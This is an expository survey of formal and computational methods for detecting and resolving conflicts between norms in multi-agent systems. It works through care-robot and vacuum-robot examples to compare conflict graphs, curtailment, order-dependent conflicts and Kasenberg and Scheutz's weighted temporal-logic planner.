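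The planner can still miss the robot's original conflict. Its norms govern actions, so a ban on the action "disclose" does not apply when the robot carries out the action "report". The robot reveals the secret, and the planner counts no violation. For the planner to detect the conflict, the designer would have to forbid reporting itself whenever a patient asks for privacy. The planner could then compare the two penalties, but its choice would be well founded only if the penalties were.

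The care robot also needs a goal to use this planner, because a sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. With three norms and no goals, the robot would have no plan. The designer could solve this by making a charged battery a goal.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's objection about certainty applies here too. Every action has fixed effects, so the designer must model the trip back to the dock as either possible or impossible. The agent can make a new plan when circumstances change, which helps if someone blocks the corridor but not if the battery is already empty.

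### Norms as points on a graph

Oren, Luck and colleagues (2008), in *An Argumentation Inspired Heuristic for Resolving Normative Conflict*, designed the conflict graph that an agent with an incomplete ranking can use, and its three methods for dropping norms. Two arrows, one in each direction, join each pair of norms that the agent cannot obey together. Besides ranking the people and groups who impose norms on it, the agent may prefer one type of norm to another, such as permissions to obligations. If it prefers one of two conflicting norms, it deletes the arrow that points at that norm. With the other arrow left in place, the graph records the conflict and shows which norm should prevail. If both arrows remain, the agent has no preference.

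Their example is Alice, who has five norms:

- She promised Bob to go to the theatre.
- She promised her sick mother to visit her in hospital.
- She must cook dinner for her friends.
- She must write a paper for her boss.
- A superior permits her to delay the paper.

The theatre conflicts with the hospital visit and cooking. Writing the paper conflicts with both of these and with the permission to delay. Alice ranks her boss above Bob, her mother and her friends, and ranks Bob above her friends. She has no preference between Bob and her mother. She prefers permissions to obligations.

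Conflicts remain after this step, so Alice must drop norms by one of the three methods. In random drop, she repeatedly picks an arrow at random and drops the norm it points at. Of the other two methods, one keeps the largest conflict-free set and the other keeps the preferred extension, which here means the largest conflict-free set that can defend itself.

Under both of the last two methods, Alice visits her mother, cooks dinner and delays the paper. The permission defeats the duty to write the paper, and the hospital visit rules out the theatre, which would otherwise have defeated the dinner. The plan seems reasonable, but the reason for it is odd. Alice has no preference between her mother and Bob, and the methods choose the hospital visit only because it leaves time for cooking. If her friends cancelled the dinner, the two promises would be tied and she would choose between her sick mother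 and the theatre at random.

The methods can also disagree. Suppose that a patient falls and the care robot has five norms for the rest of the evening:

- Stay with the patient (from the health ministry).
- Play music in the day room (from the activities manager).
- Deliver the post (from the office).
- Water the plants (from the office).
- Make no noise (from the night manager).

If the robot stays with the patient, it cannot play music in the day room, deliver the post or water the plants. The "stay" norm comes from the ministry, which outranks everyone else, so arrows lead from it to the other three norms and none lead back. Playing music also conflicts with making no noise. Those two norms come from managers of equal rank, so arrows lead both ways between them.

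| Method | Norms the robot keeps |
|---|---|
| Random drop | "stay" and "no noise" in two runs out of three, and "stay" alone in the others |
| Largest conflict-free set | "post", "plants", and either "music" or "no noise" |
| Preferred extension | "stay" and "no noise" |

No arrow points at "stay", so random drop always keeps it. The robot drops "no noise" if it draws the arrow from "music" to "no noise" before either of the two arrows that point at "music". It then drops "music" as well, because "stay" defeats it, so it has given up "no noise" unnecessarily. Preferred extension avoids this because "stay" protects "no noise" by defeating "music".

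The largest conflict-free set keeps three norms, one more than the preferred extension, but it leaves the patient alone on the floor. Choosing a set by size ignores the direction of the arrows and therefore the ranking of the norms, so it is unsuitable whenever one important norm conflicts with several trivial ones.

Oren and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated graphs with 16 norms and between 0 and 241 conflicts, averaging ten runs for each number of conflicts. They measured how many norms each method kept. Preferred extension kept more than random drop, except when there were so few or so many conflicts that the methods gave similar results. The largest conflict-free set kept the most by definition. But leaving the patient scores higher on this measure than staying with him, so the measure does not show which method makes better decisions.

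Preferred extension sometimes fails to settle a conflict. If each of three norms defeats the next in a circle, no set of them can defend itself, and the agent drops all three even though it could obey any one. Oren and colleagues acknowledged that such loops cause problems and left them to future work. They also left open whether several promises to friends can together outweigh one to a boss.

The model is otherwise deliberately simple. It leaves out conditions and time, and an agent that ignores a norm once will always ignore it. The designer has to list which outcomes exclude each other, and the list contains only pairs, so the robot with three errands would again miss the conflict among all three.

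### Colouring the graph

Johnny Joyce extended the conflict graph in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation written in 2020 and made public in 2025. Graph colouring assigns each point a colour so that no two connected points share one. Norms of the same colour in a conflict graph therefore never conflict. Joyce's basic method scores each colour and keeps only the norms of the highest-scoring colour. An extended version then adds any other norm that does not conflict with those already kept.

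The designer chooses how to score the colours. For example, the score can be the number of norms of each colour, or the number of times a norm of that colour outranks one it conflicts with. Any of the legal maxims can be used to rank the norms.

The example of the fallen patient needs only two colours, one for "stay" and "no noise" and the other for "music", "post" and "plants". If the designer scores colours by their number of norms, the second colour scores higher and the robot leaves the patient. If the designer scores them by rank, the first colour gets 3 points, because "stay" outranks three norms it conflicts with, and the second gets none. The robot then stays with the patient and makes no noise.

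But scoring by rank can also drop the most important norm. Suppose the nursing home has four norms, ranked from highest to lowest with the last two tied: report falls to the nurse, protect a patient's privacy, enter every incident in the ward's log, and answer relatives' questions. When a patient falls and asks for privacy, the privacy norm conflicts with each of the other three, which are compatible with one another. One colour therefore covers privacy alone, and the other covers the remaining norms. Privacy scores 2 because it outranks the log and the relatives' questions. The other colour scores 1 because only reporting outranks privacy. The agent therefore keeps privacy and drops the other three norms, including the duty to report the fall.

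The robot therefore keeps the secret and drops the other three norms, including the one that the home ranked highest. The extended version does not help, since all three conflict with privacy. In his tests, Joyce subtracted a point whenever a norm lost to a higher-ranked one, but this does not help either, because the scores become 1 for privacy and −1 for the other colour. Preferred extension gives the better result, because reporting defeats privacy, which leaves the robot free to report the fall, write the log and answer the relatives.

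Joyce proved that his basic method always yields a set of norms that can defend itself. The proof is correct but guarantees little, because he treats every conflict as an attack in both directions. Each norm therefore attacks any norm that attacks it, so any conflict-free set can defend itself, including the set that leaves the patient on the floor. He also proved that the extended method leaves out no norm that the chosen set defends.

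He tested both versions on random graphs with 16 norms, as Oren and colleagues had done, and both kept more norms than random drop. He also measured how often the norms his methods kept outranked the conflicting norms they dropped, which reflects the quality of a decision better than the number of norms kept. To his surprise, the extended version scored no better than the basic one. Because the graphs were random, the tests do not show how the methods handle norms that people have written.

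Two other versions keep every norm but limit each lower-scoring norm to situations where it does not conflict with a higher-scoring one. For instance, a worker whose duty to work from nine to five conflicts with a lunch break at noon would still work before and after lunch. Joyce showed that the running time of both versions grows at most with the cube of the number of norms, but he did not test them.

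## Finding conflicts and rewriting the norms, 2007 to 2019

A program can also narrow a norm instead of dropping it, as in the example of the worker's lunch break. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008) called this curtailment in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*. They combined it with a test that finds exactly where two norms overlap, so that a program narrows one of them only as much as the overlap requires.

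### Finding the overlap

In their notation, a norm names an agent, a role and an action. It also carries three times: when someone issued it, when it takes effect and when it expires. The action can contain variables, which the designer restricts with constraints such as X ≥ 10. Their main example concerns a sensor, s1, that an agent deploys at a position (X, Y) on a grid:

- Obligation: deploy s1 where X is from 10 to 50 and Y is from 5 to 45.
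- Prohibition: do not deploy s1 where X is from 5 to 60 and Y is from 15 to 40.

The program applies three tests:

1. It tries to unify the norms, which means filling in their variables so that the agent, role and action become identical. This succeeds here if the two Xs stand for the same number and so do the two Ys. It would fail if the prohibition concerned a different sensor.
2. It checks that the constraints of both norms can hold together. They can, where X is from 10 to 50 and Y is from 15 to 40.
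3. It checks that the periods in which the norms are active overlap. The example gives no dates, so assume that they do.

The norms pass all three tests, so the program reports a conflict in that rectangle. (Vasconcelos and colleagues print the upper limit for X as 60, and the later survey by Santos and colleagues repeats the slip, but the obligation stops at 50.)

Unification also shows which agents a conflict affects. In an earlier version of the method, Kollingbaum and colleagues considered a norm that permits any agent to send a particular bid and another that forbids agent ag2 to send any bid. The norms unify only if the agent is ag2 and the bid is the permitted one, so every other agent may still send that bid.

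### Curtailing a norm

To curtail the prohibition on deploying the sensor, the program makes a copy of it for each limit in the obligation and adds the opposite of that limit:

- X < 10 leaves a ban where X is from 5 up to, but not including, 10.
- X > 50 leaves a ban where X is above 50 and at most 60.
- Y < 5 is impossible, because the prohibition starts at Y = 15.
- Y > 45 is impossible, because the prohibition ends at Y = 40.

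The program discards the two impossible copies and replaces the original prohibition with the other two. The agent must still keep the sensor out of two strips at the sides, but the prohibition no longer applies to any position that the obligation covers.

For the care robot, curtailing a norm can give a better result than ranking the norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave conditional norms out of their method, but a separate set of rules can issue a norm when an event occurs. Suppose a patient's fall produces a duty to disclose the fall to the nurse, and the patient's request produces a ban on disclosing anything to anyone. Curtailing the ban leaves two narrower bans. The robot must not disclose anything other than the fall, and it must not disclose anything to anyone other than the nurse. It therefore reports the fall to the nurse, but it may not tell the patient's relatives about it or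 tell the nurse what else the patient has confided. In defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, a privacy norm overridden by the reporting norm imposes no duty of silence at all that evening.

This advantage depends on how much detail the designer includes. If the designer writes only "disclose" in both norms, without specifying what or to whom, the norms overlap completely and the program deletes whichever one it curtails. The designer must also describe reporting as a kind of disclosing, or supply that link as a domain axiom.

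Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer write policies that determine which norm to curtail. One such policy, lex posterior, curtails the norm with the earlier date of issue. If no policy covers a conflict, the program curtails the norm it is currently adding. Without a policy, the care robot would therefore keep the fall secret if its privacy norm was added first and report it if its reporting norm was added first. The result is arbitrary unless that order reflects a decision by the managers. An earlier version always curtailed the prohibition, to leave agents as many choices as possible.

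### When an overlap is not a conflict

An agent that deploys the sensor at (20, 10) seems to obey both norms, because the position is within the obligation's limits and the prohibition only starts at Y = 15. If coordinates are whole numbers, the obligation covers 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions and the prohibition rules out 1,066 of them, which leaves 615 where the agent could deploy the sensor without violating either norm. If deploying it at one position is enough to fulfil the obligation, the norms do not conflict.

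Whether one is enough depends on how the variables are read. Vasconcelos and colleagues read them as universal, "for simplicity", which would oblige the agent to deploy one sensor at all 1,681 positions. They acknowledge that obligations normally require an existential reading, under which the agent must choose some position within the limits. Their compliance test also accepts a single action within an obligation's scope. By that test, the agent at (20, 10) complies with both norms that the program reported as conflicting.

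The universal reading is correct for prohibitions and for permissions that let the agent choose any position in an area. When such a permission overlaps with a prohibition, the agent is both permitted and forbidden to use each position in the overlap. But if a single action can fulfil an obligation, the obligation conflicts with a prohibition only when the prohibition covers every way of fulfilling it for as long as the obligation lasts. The three tests therefore report some conflicts between such obligations and prohibitions that do not exist.

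A false alarm can do harm because the program then changes a norm unnecessarily. Suppose the prohibition marks a minefield. After curtailment, the agent may deploy the sensor at (30, 30), in the middle of the mines, although it had 615 safe positions available.

Curtailing the obligation instead avoids the minefield but leaves two copies of the obligation, one for the strip below Y = 15 and one for the strip above Y = 40. The program adds both copies to the agent's norms, and each requires its own action, so the agent has to deploy the same sensor in two places. Keeping only one copy would avoid this. When discussing the prohibition, Vasconcelos and colleagues mention that a single copy would also resolve the conflict, but they prefer to keep as much of the original norm as possible.

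The survey by Santos and colleagues contains a smaller example in which the conflict is real. An agent must not deploy at X if 5 ≤ X < 10, and must deploy at X where 8 < X < 10. The prohibition covers every position that would fulfil the obligation, so curtailing the obligation deletes it. Curtailing the prohibition instead reduces it to 5 ≤ X ≤ 8 and leaves the obligation intact.

The same holds for any obligation that a single action can fulfil. If some way of fulfilling it is allowed, there is no conflict to resolve. If no way is allowed, curtailing the obligation removes it entirely, and the agent no longer has any duty to deploy. By choosing which norm to curtail, the designer then decides which one matters more, as with a priority relation, although curtailing the prohibition does less damage than dropping it.

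### Automata, ontologies and revised rules

Santos and colleagues also describe other groups' methods for finding conflicts. Fenech and colleagues (2008, 2009) check contracts written in a formal language called CL. Their program builds an automaton, a network of states linked by actions, that accepts every sequence of actions satisfying the contracts. A conflict appears as a state from which every next step would violate a contract. For example, one contract might oblige a supplier to ship goods once the customer has paid, while another forbids shipping after a safety alert. An alert followed by a payment leads to such a state. The method also detects conflicts between duties to perform mutually exclusive actions, if the designer has listed those actions as mutually exclusive. It detects conflicts before the agents start, but people have to resolve them.

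Da Silva and Zahn's Conflict Checker, published in 2014, uses an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they are related. An extension of the program passes norms along these relations. For example, a norm that applies to a university passes to its computing institute, then to the institute's professors, including one named John. The program can then compare that norm with John's other norms. If a designer records reporting as a special case of disclosing, the program can use that link to find the care robot's conflict.

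OWL-POLAR, by Şensoy and colleagues, also uses an ontology. To predict a conflict between two norms, it describes a situation in which the conflict could arise and uses a standard reasoning program to check whether the description is consistent. It can also find norms that never have any effect, because they either never become active or expire as soon as they do.

Its most unusual feature is that it can resolve a conflict by making one of the norms expire. Each norm has a condition that ends it, and a planner searches for actions that would bring this condition about, preferring those least burdensome to the agent. Suppose the care robot's privacy norm ends when the patient releases the robot from it. The planner could then suggest asking the patient whether the robot may tell the nurse. A tactful human carer would probably do the same, and the robot doesn't have to rank the norms or violate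 either one. However, the conflict remains if the patient refuses.

Li uses machine learning to revise the norms of a lower-ranked institution so that they fit those of a higher-ranked one. The program generates every possible sequence of events and finds those in which something is true according to one institution and false according to the other. It then uses these sequences as negative examples for inductive logic programming, a technique that revises a set of logical rules until they no longer produce the unwanted results. The program finds every possible revision, each of which is certain to remove the conflict, and chooses the one that changes the original rules least.

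Choosing the smallest change respects the institution that has to change its rules, but the size of a change doesn't reliably show how much it matters. Deleting one short confidentiality rule could be a smaller revision than adding exceptions to several other rules, yet patients might lose far more from it.

### The cost of staying free of conflicts

Comparing two norms is usually fast. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume a unification algorithm that runs in time proportional to the size of the norms. Keeping a set of norms free of conflicts is harder. When someone adds a norm, their program compares it with every existing norm and curtails one of the two wherever it finds a conflict. If the program curtails the new norm, each conflicting norm with c limits can split it into c copies, and the program must compare each copy with the next existing norm. After n conflicting norms, there can be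 cⁿ copies. With four limits per norm, as in the sensor example, ten conflicts could produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 copies.

If the program splits the existing norms instead, ten conflicts produce at most 40 copies, because it splits each norm only once. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely, since a new norm rarely conflicts with all the others and the program discards any copy that it can never apply. They also suggest limiting the number of copies.

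The program also keeps a history of the norms so that it can undo a curtailment. When someone withdraws a norm, the program goes back to the norms as they stood just before that one was added, then adds the later ones again in order. If the duty to deploy the sensor ended, the ban would cover its original area again. A designer who had rewritten the ban by hand might easily forget to restore it.

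Removing every conflict before the agents start is difficult because some conflicts depend on circumstances that nobody knows when writing the norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a rescue mission whose commander must evacuate stranded aid workers and must not share pictures from the team's drones. He can obey both norms as long as his helicopters can reach the workers. When worsening weather grounds the helicopters, only another team can carry out the rescue, and it needs the pictures, so the two norms conflict.

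Santos and colleagues report a stronger result by Gaertner and colleagues (2007), who studied "normative structures", networks of activities in which agents' messages create and remove norms. Gaertner and colleagues translated these networks into coloured Petri nets, a standard model of processes that run side by side, and used known results about these nets to prove that guaranteeing freedom from conflict at design time is intractable. A designer therefore cannot expect any general method to finish the check in a reasonable time for a large system.

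*Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) develops the same model and illustrates it with an electronic marketplace, where buyers and sellers move through activities such as negotiation, payment and delivery. An agreement in one activity can create a duty in another. During delivery, for example, a warehouse manager has to deliver 50 kilograms of copper to one client by a deadline and must not deliver iron to another client before then. Each activity keeps its own record of norms, so no central record can fail or slow the marketplace down. The program resolves conflicts when they arise.

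Ontologies also add to the computation required. Predicting a conflict in OWL-POLAR is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Planning how to make a norm expire is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

| Task | Stated worst case |
|---|---|
| Unify two norms | linear |
| Add a norm to a conflict-free set, with curtailment | exponential |
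| Predict a conflict from an ontology in OWL-POLAR | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Plan how to make a norm expire in OWL-POLAR | PSPACE-complete |
| Guarantee at design time that a normative structure has no conflicts | intractable |
| Resolve a conflict in a normative structure at run time | linear |

Because prediction takes so much computation, Aphale and colleagues (2013) check only the activities that matter most for the agent's goals. They weight each activity by how often it appears in plans for a goal, how much effort it takes to reach the goal from there, and how likely the activity is to succeed. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it uses probability only to decide where to look for conflicts, so Kasenberg and Scheutz's complaint about certainty still applies.

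### The 2017 survey as evidence

The survey by Santos and colleagues sorts methods by whether they work at design time or run time, and by whether they can find indirect conflicts as well as direct ones. The 28 papers on detection divide about equally between design time and run time, while 19 of the 26 papers on resolution use run-time methods.

Santos and colleagues concluded that no single method is best. They advised designers to choose a method by seven criteria, including what the norms need to express, whether the method has a working program, which relations between actions it can take into account and how long it takes to run. The criteria do not include uncertainty about the outcomes of actions.

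Combining the methods to make up for their individual weaknesses is often impossible. The ANA and NBDI architectures, for instance, resolve conflicts using numerical motivations that other systems do not record. Most methods that handle indirect conflicts work only within one particular architecture.

The survey is more encouraging about speed, since most of the methods it analysed run in linear or polynomial time. Santos and colleagues could not confirm the published figures for several others because the papers left out parts of the algorithms. They compared the methods on paper rather than running them on a common set of norms, so the survey cannot show how often each one finds a conflict that matters or raises a false alarm.

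Several of the survey's authors had also developed methods it covers, including the Conflict Checker and curtailment. But their most serious criticism, that every detection method compares norms in pairs, applies to their own work too. They also found almost no work on the moral side of norm conflicts, which they considered a serious gap at a time when companies were developing autonomous vehicles.

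### Three ward visits

Suppose the care robot must visit three patients between two and three o'clock, and each visit takes 25 minutes. Any two visits fit into the hour, but all three take 75 minutes, so the robot must miss at least one. A program that compares the norms two at a time finds no conflict in any pair and approves the set.

The conflict graph misses this conflict, as it did with the three errands. Curtailment does not help either, because the definition by Vasconcelos and colleagues requires one of the two norms to be a prohibition, and all three visits are obligations.

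Comparing three norms at a time would solve this case but not the general problem. If each visit took 16 minutes, any three would fit into 48 minutes, but four would need 64. To find every conflict, a program has to check groups of every size. Fifty norms form 19,600 groups of three and more than a quadrillion groups of all sizes.

Some conflicts of this kind are still easy to find. A robot with a list of visits and one hour to make them only needs to add up the times. This works because someone has recognised that the visits share that limited hour. If they also share limited battery charge or access to a lift, someone has to add those calculations too.

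The detection methods in the survey have this limitation, but some other formal approaches do not. When supplied with the fact that the robot cannot make all three visits, input/output logic finds three maximal sets, each containing two of the visits. The planner by Shams and colleagues can also choose which visit to skip. Kasenberg and Scheutz are right that the usual detection programs are insufficient here, but earlier work had already produced ways to represent such a conflict.

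### Checking several norms together

Silvestre, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *A Platform for Detection and Resolution of Conflicts among Multiple Norms*, set out to fill this gap. Two of them had also worked on the 2017 survey. Their example has three norms about clothes:

- The agent must wear a red shirt on 1 March 2015.
- It must not wear red trousers at any time in 2015.
- From 1 February 2015, its shirt and trousers must be the same colour.

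The agent can obey any two of these norms on 1 March, but not all three. Their program finds the conflict in three steps:

1. It groups the norms that share a context, an addressee and an action, here "dress".
2. It makes a copy of each norm and rewrites the copy as a permission. The duty to wear a red shirt becomes permission to wear one, and the ban on red trousers becomes permission to wear trousers of any other colour. The third norm becomes permission to wear a shirt and trousers of some colour X, which must be the same for both.
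3. It checks whether the agent could use all the permissions in a group at once, starting with pairs and continuing with larger groups until it reaches the whole set.

The rewriting gives the program a single kind of norm to compare, but it also treats every permission as one the agent will use. Permission to wear a blue shirt on 1 March would count as a conflict with the duty to wear a red one, even though the agent could wear red.

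Silvestre and colleagues describe the problem as intrinsically exponential, and the grouping in step 1 keeps the search manageable. But it also prevents the program from comparing norms about different actions. The care robot's duties to report and not to disclose would go into separate groups, so the program would miss the conflict between them. The three ward visits would be in the same group, but they conflict only because of how long they take. This is an indirect conflict, and the method handles only direct ones. The method is an advance for norms like those about clothes, but it does not handle conflicts like these two, which are troublesome in practice.

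The program offers six strategies for resolving a conflict among several norms, three that remove norms and three that change them. The simplest removes every norm that contains a variable, because in this system several norms can conflict only if one of them has a variable. In the example, the agent would no longer have to match its shirt and trousers. Removing that norm may be harmless, but the strategy would also remove a norm with a variable if it were the most important one in the set. Another strategy repeatedly removes the norm that takes part in the most conflicts. In the earlier example of the fallen patient, it would remove the duty to stay with him.

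### Conflicts that depend on the order of events

Whether two norms conflict can also depend on what happens first. Belchior, dos Santos and da Silva (2018), in *Strategies for Resolving Normative Conflict That Depends on Execution Order*, consider norms that begin or end with events whose dates nobody knows in advance. Transferred to the care home, their example has three norms about giving a patient's family news:

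- The robot must give them news after the doctor has called.
- It must not do so after the patient has asked for privacy.
- It may do so until the patient goes home.

The first two norms conflict once both events have happened, in either order. The second and third conflict only if the patient asks for privacy before going home. To find these conflicts, the program tries every possible order of the events and reports each one that leads to a conflict. The number of possible orders grows from six for three events to 3,628,800 for ten.

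At design time, the program resolves a conflict by shortening the period in which one of the norms applies. It shortens the norm that would still apply for part of its original period. If the doctor calls before the patient asks for privacy, the duty to inform the family ends when the patient asks. If the patient asks first, the ban on telling the family ends when the doctor calls, and the robot tells them. But a patient who asked for privacy in the morning is unlikely to accept a call from the doctor that afternoon as a reason to tell the family.

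When two norms apply for exactly the same period, shortening one would delete it. The program then decides by modality, dropping a prohibition that conflicts with an obligation and a permission that conflicts with a prohibition. The designer can change this order of precedence.

Belchior and colleagues also propose a run-time method, which extends a planner to avoid sequences of actions that lead to a conflict. If a ban on opening a cupboard begins when the cupboard is locked, for example, a robot that has to lock it and fetch something from it can fetch the item first. The robot violates no norm, and no norm has to change. The method works only if the events that start and end the norms are actions, so it cannot plan around a patient's fall. Like the design-time method, it deals with norms in pairs, and the robot with three ward visits would find no order that let it complete them all.

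## The 2018 argument that earlier approaches fail in real domains, and the planner offered instead

Almost none of the systems described so far take into account how likely an agent is to succeed in obeying a norm. In 2018, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University criticized earlier work for this omission, among other problems, and proposed a planner to address it.

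### The argument

Kasenberg and Scheutz began with what an agent needs in order to live among people. Its norms must depend on context, since not all of them apply everywhere. It must be able to cite them when someone blames it, and to learn new ones, perhaps from a single spoken instruction. They concluded that an agent has to store its norms explicitly, and that a conflict between two norms must not disable the others. Their case that earlier approaches fall short has five premises:

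- Human norms conflict routinely.
- Logics of obligation either explode when norms conflict or give up principles that seem self-evident.
- These logics assume that the outcome of every action is certain.
- A priority relation can leave norms tied or incomparable.
- Agents that only maximise rewards hold no explicit norms, so they cannot tell which courses of action the norms leave open.

They offered no figures for how often norms conflict, and the frequency depends on what counts as a conflict. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, defines a conflict as any situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms. A single norm can therefore produce a conflict, such as a duty to keep a floor clean at all times while people keep dirtying it. But a care robot with a one-in-twenty chance of both reporting a fall and getting back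 to its dock faces no conflict under this definition. The rest of the argument requires only that norms often clash in everyday life, which few people would dispute.

The explosion objection holds for standard deontic logic, but not for input/output logic or defeasible deontic logic. Kasenberg's summary is milder on this point than the joint paper. It mentions curtailment and nonmonotonic logics as existing ways to handle conflicts, and its main criticism is that they assume that outcomes are certain.

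The remedy that Kasenberg and Scheutz sketched within deontic logic does not work as it stands. They proposed that if O(p) and O(q) conflict and q outranks p, the agent may refrain from p, written P(¬p). In standard deontic logic, P(¬p) means that p is not obligatory, which contradicts O(p), so adding the principle would cause an explosion instead of preventing one. The principle makes sense only in a logic where a stronger norm can defeat a weaker one, such as defeasible deontic logic.

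Their planner avoids the problem by not using deontic logic. It treats norms as statements about the future that the agent tries to make true, and derives no obligations from them, so deontic explosion cannot occur. But it also cannot infer one duty from another, and Kasenberg acknowledged that its language is not sufficient for complex reasoning about duties. The planner thus gives up more of deontic logic than the logics they criticised for weakening one or two principles.

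The premise that earlier approaches treat outcomes as certain is the strongest, since it holds for every logic discussed so far and for the planner by Shams and colleagues. The exceptions come from outside deontic logic, and Kasenberg and Scheutz listed several of them. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010) had put deontic norms into a Markov decision process, which models the possible states of the world, the actions available in each and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Their agent reasons about the consequences of violating a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz mentioned this system without explaining where it falls short.

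Roboticists had also planned under uncertainty with goals written in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. Ding and colleagues (2011) maximised the probability of meeting such goals but did not consider conflicting ones. Lacerda and colleagues (2015) allowed for a goal that an agent can meet only in part, but considered only one formula. Three other groups let an agent skip a time step for a penalty, which is the central technique of the 2018 planner, but only in worlds without chance. Kasenberg and Scheutz's contribution was to combine these existing methods to handle several conflicting norms.

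Ties are a problem for incomplete rankings but not for total ones, and earlier systems with numerical motivations or penalties could already compare norms of equal rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly give each norm a weight, but ties are still possible because two norms can have equal weights.

### Agents that hold only rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain someone's observed behaviour. Some researchers proposed this as a way to give machines human values without writing them down.

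Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, objected that an agent that has learned only rewards can reproduce good behaviour without being able to explain it. Calling a nurse for someone in pain and holding that person's hand look like different behaviours, but both may fulfil the same norm. Such an agent cannot cite a norm when someone asks for its reasons, and its owner cannot fix a mistake by correcting the norm behind it.

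They added a mathematical objection. In the usual setting, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the best action in a state is the same however the agent got there. But some norms depend on the past. Suppose a robot carries medicine from a pharmacy along a corridor to a ward, then returns for more. In the corridor, it should head for the ward if it came from the pharmacy, and for the pharmacy if it came from the ward. If the state records only that the robot is in the corridor, no reward function leads it to do both. A fixed choice of direction is wrong half the time, and a random choice is also wrong half the time on average.

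Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the objection with a simulated care robot that should help a patient only while he consents. The patient occasionally signals consent or its withdrawal. The state does not include the last signal, so the robot has to remember it. In each of 500 trials, a standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned a policy from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, and that policy was wrong in between 30 and 70 per cent of time steps.

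Kasenberg and colleagues accepted that adding the patient's last signal to the state would work here, but argued that designers cannot know in advance what an agent must remember for norms it has yet to learn. Recording the agent's whole history would not help, because it would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. Their method learns norms as temporal formulas and derives what the agent must remember from each formula.

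This is a fair point about programs that must discover norms by themselves, but the experiment does not compare the two methods on equal terms. The robot that behaved correctly ran their planner with the consent norm already written in. They did not show their learning method recovering the norm, and expected this to take a long time because the formula is complex.

The objection also does not rule out using rewards, because the 2018 planner itself minimises a sum of costs, which is mathematically the same as maximising a sum of negative rewards. It succeeds because its states include the necessary memory. A reward-only agent lacks both that memory and a separate record of each norm. Combining explicit principles with reinforcement learning has since attracted wider interest, and *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) presents such hybrids as a promising alternative to either approach alone.

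### How the planner works

The planner represents each norm as a pair (w, φ), where w is a positive number for the norm's importance and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, the care robot's duty to report falls could be written as always(fall → eventually(report)).

A program first turns each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads what happens at each time step. The reporting norm needs only two states, "nothing to report" and "report pending". A fall moves the automaton into the second state and a report moves it back. The robot obeys the norm if the automaton never stays in "report pending" forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz used deterministic Rabin automata, which accept or reject an endless sequence of events according to which states they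 visit infinitely often.

An agent that merely maximised its chance of obeying every norm would have no guidance in a conflict. If the chance is zero whatever it does, all courses of action are equally good. The planner therefore gives the agent a further choice at every time step, which is to keep or suspend each norm:

1. If the agent keeps a norm, the automaton for that norm reads the current step as usual.
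2. If the agent suspends it, the automaton stays where it was, as if the step had not happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight w.
3. The planner multiplies a payment at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so later violations count for less.
4. The violation cost is the sum of these payments over all steps and all norms.

For a single norm, the cost is Σ γᵗ · w · sₜ, where sₜ is 1 if the agent suspends the norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it. Without a discount, breaking any norm forever would have infinite cost, so the planner could not compare two such violations.

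The planner then combines the Markov decision process with the automata. Each combined state specifies the state of the world and of every automaton, so it contains all the history needed to evaluate the norms. The planner looks for groups of states in which the agent can remain forever while every automaton accepts. It computes the lowest expected cost from each state by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates each state's cost from the states that can follow it until the estimates settle. The lowest-cost behaviour within such a group may skip a state that the agent has to keep visiting. An occasional random action would prevent this, but a tighter restriction on the agent's actions was enough in all the paper's tests.

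The agent plans once, before it starts. At every step, it reconsiders which of its past steps to count as suspended, given what has happened since. An unlucky outcome can therefore change both that choice and what the agent does next.

Unlike a ranking, this lets the care robot's decision depend on its chance of getting back to its dock. Suppose nobody has asked for privacy, a missed report carries a single penalty of 50, and a robot stranded with an empty battery incurs a penalty of 2 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, being stranded forever carries a discounted penalty of about 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. If the robot has a 95 per cent chance of getting back from the nurses' station, the expected penalty for the trip is 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is less than 50, so the robot goes. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is 190, and it stays in its dock. The planner also considers all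 norms together, so it would find that the robot cannot make all three ward visits and would skip the one with the lowest penalty for being missed.

### Four scenarios with a vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated robot that cleans two rooms while a person moves between them and makes messes. The robot has up to four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean at all times (weight 1).
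- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or allow them to come to harm (weight 40,000).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).

At each step the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, except in the last scenario, makes a mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the battery, which the robot can recharge only at its dock. The discount factor is 0.99 throughout.

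In the simplest scenario the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can never fully obey because new messes keep appearing and the battery runs down. It cleans for as long as it can, then suspends the norm while it recharges. If it never recharged, its battery would run out and it would have to suspend the norm forever.

In the second scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates within three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot goes to clean it up.

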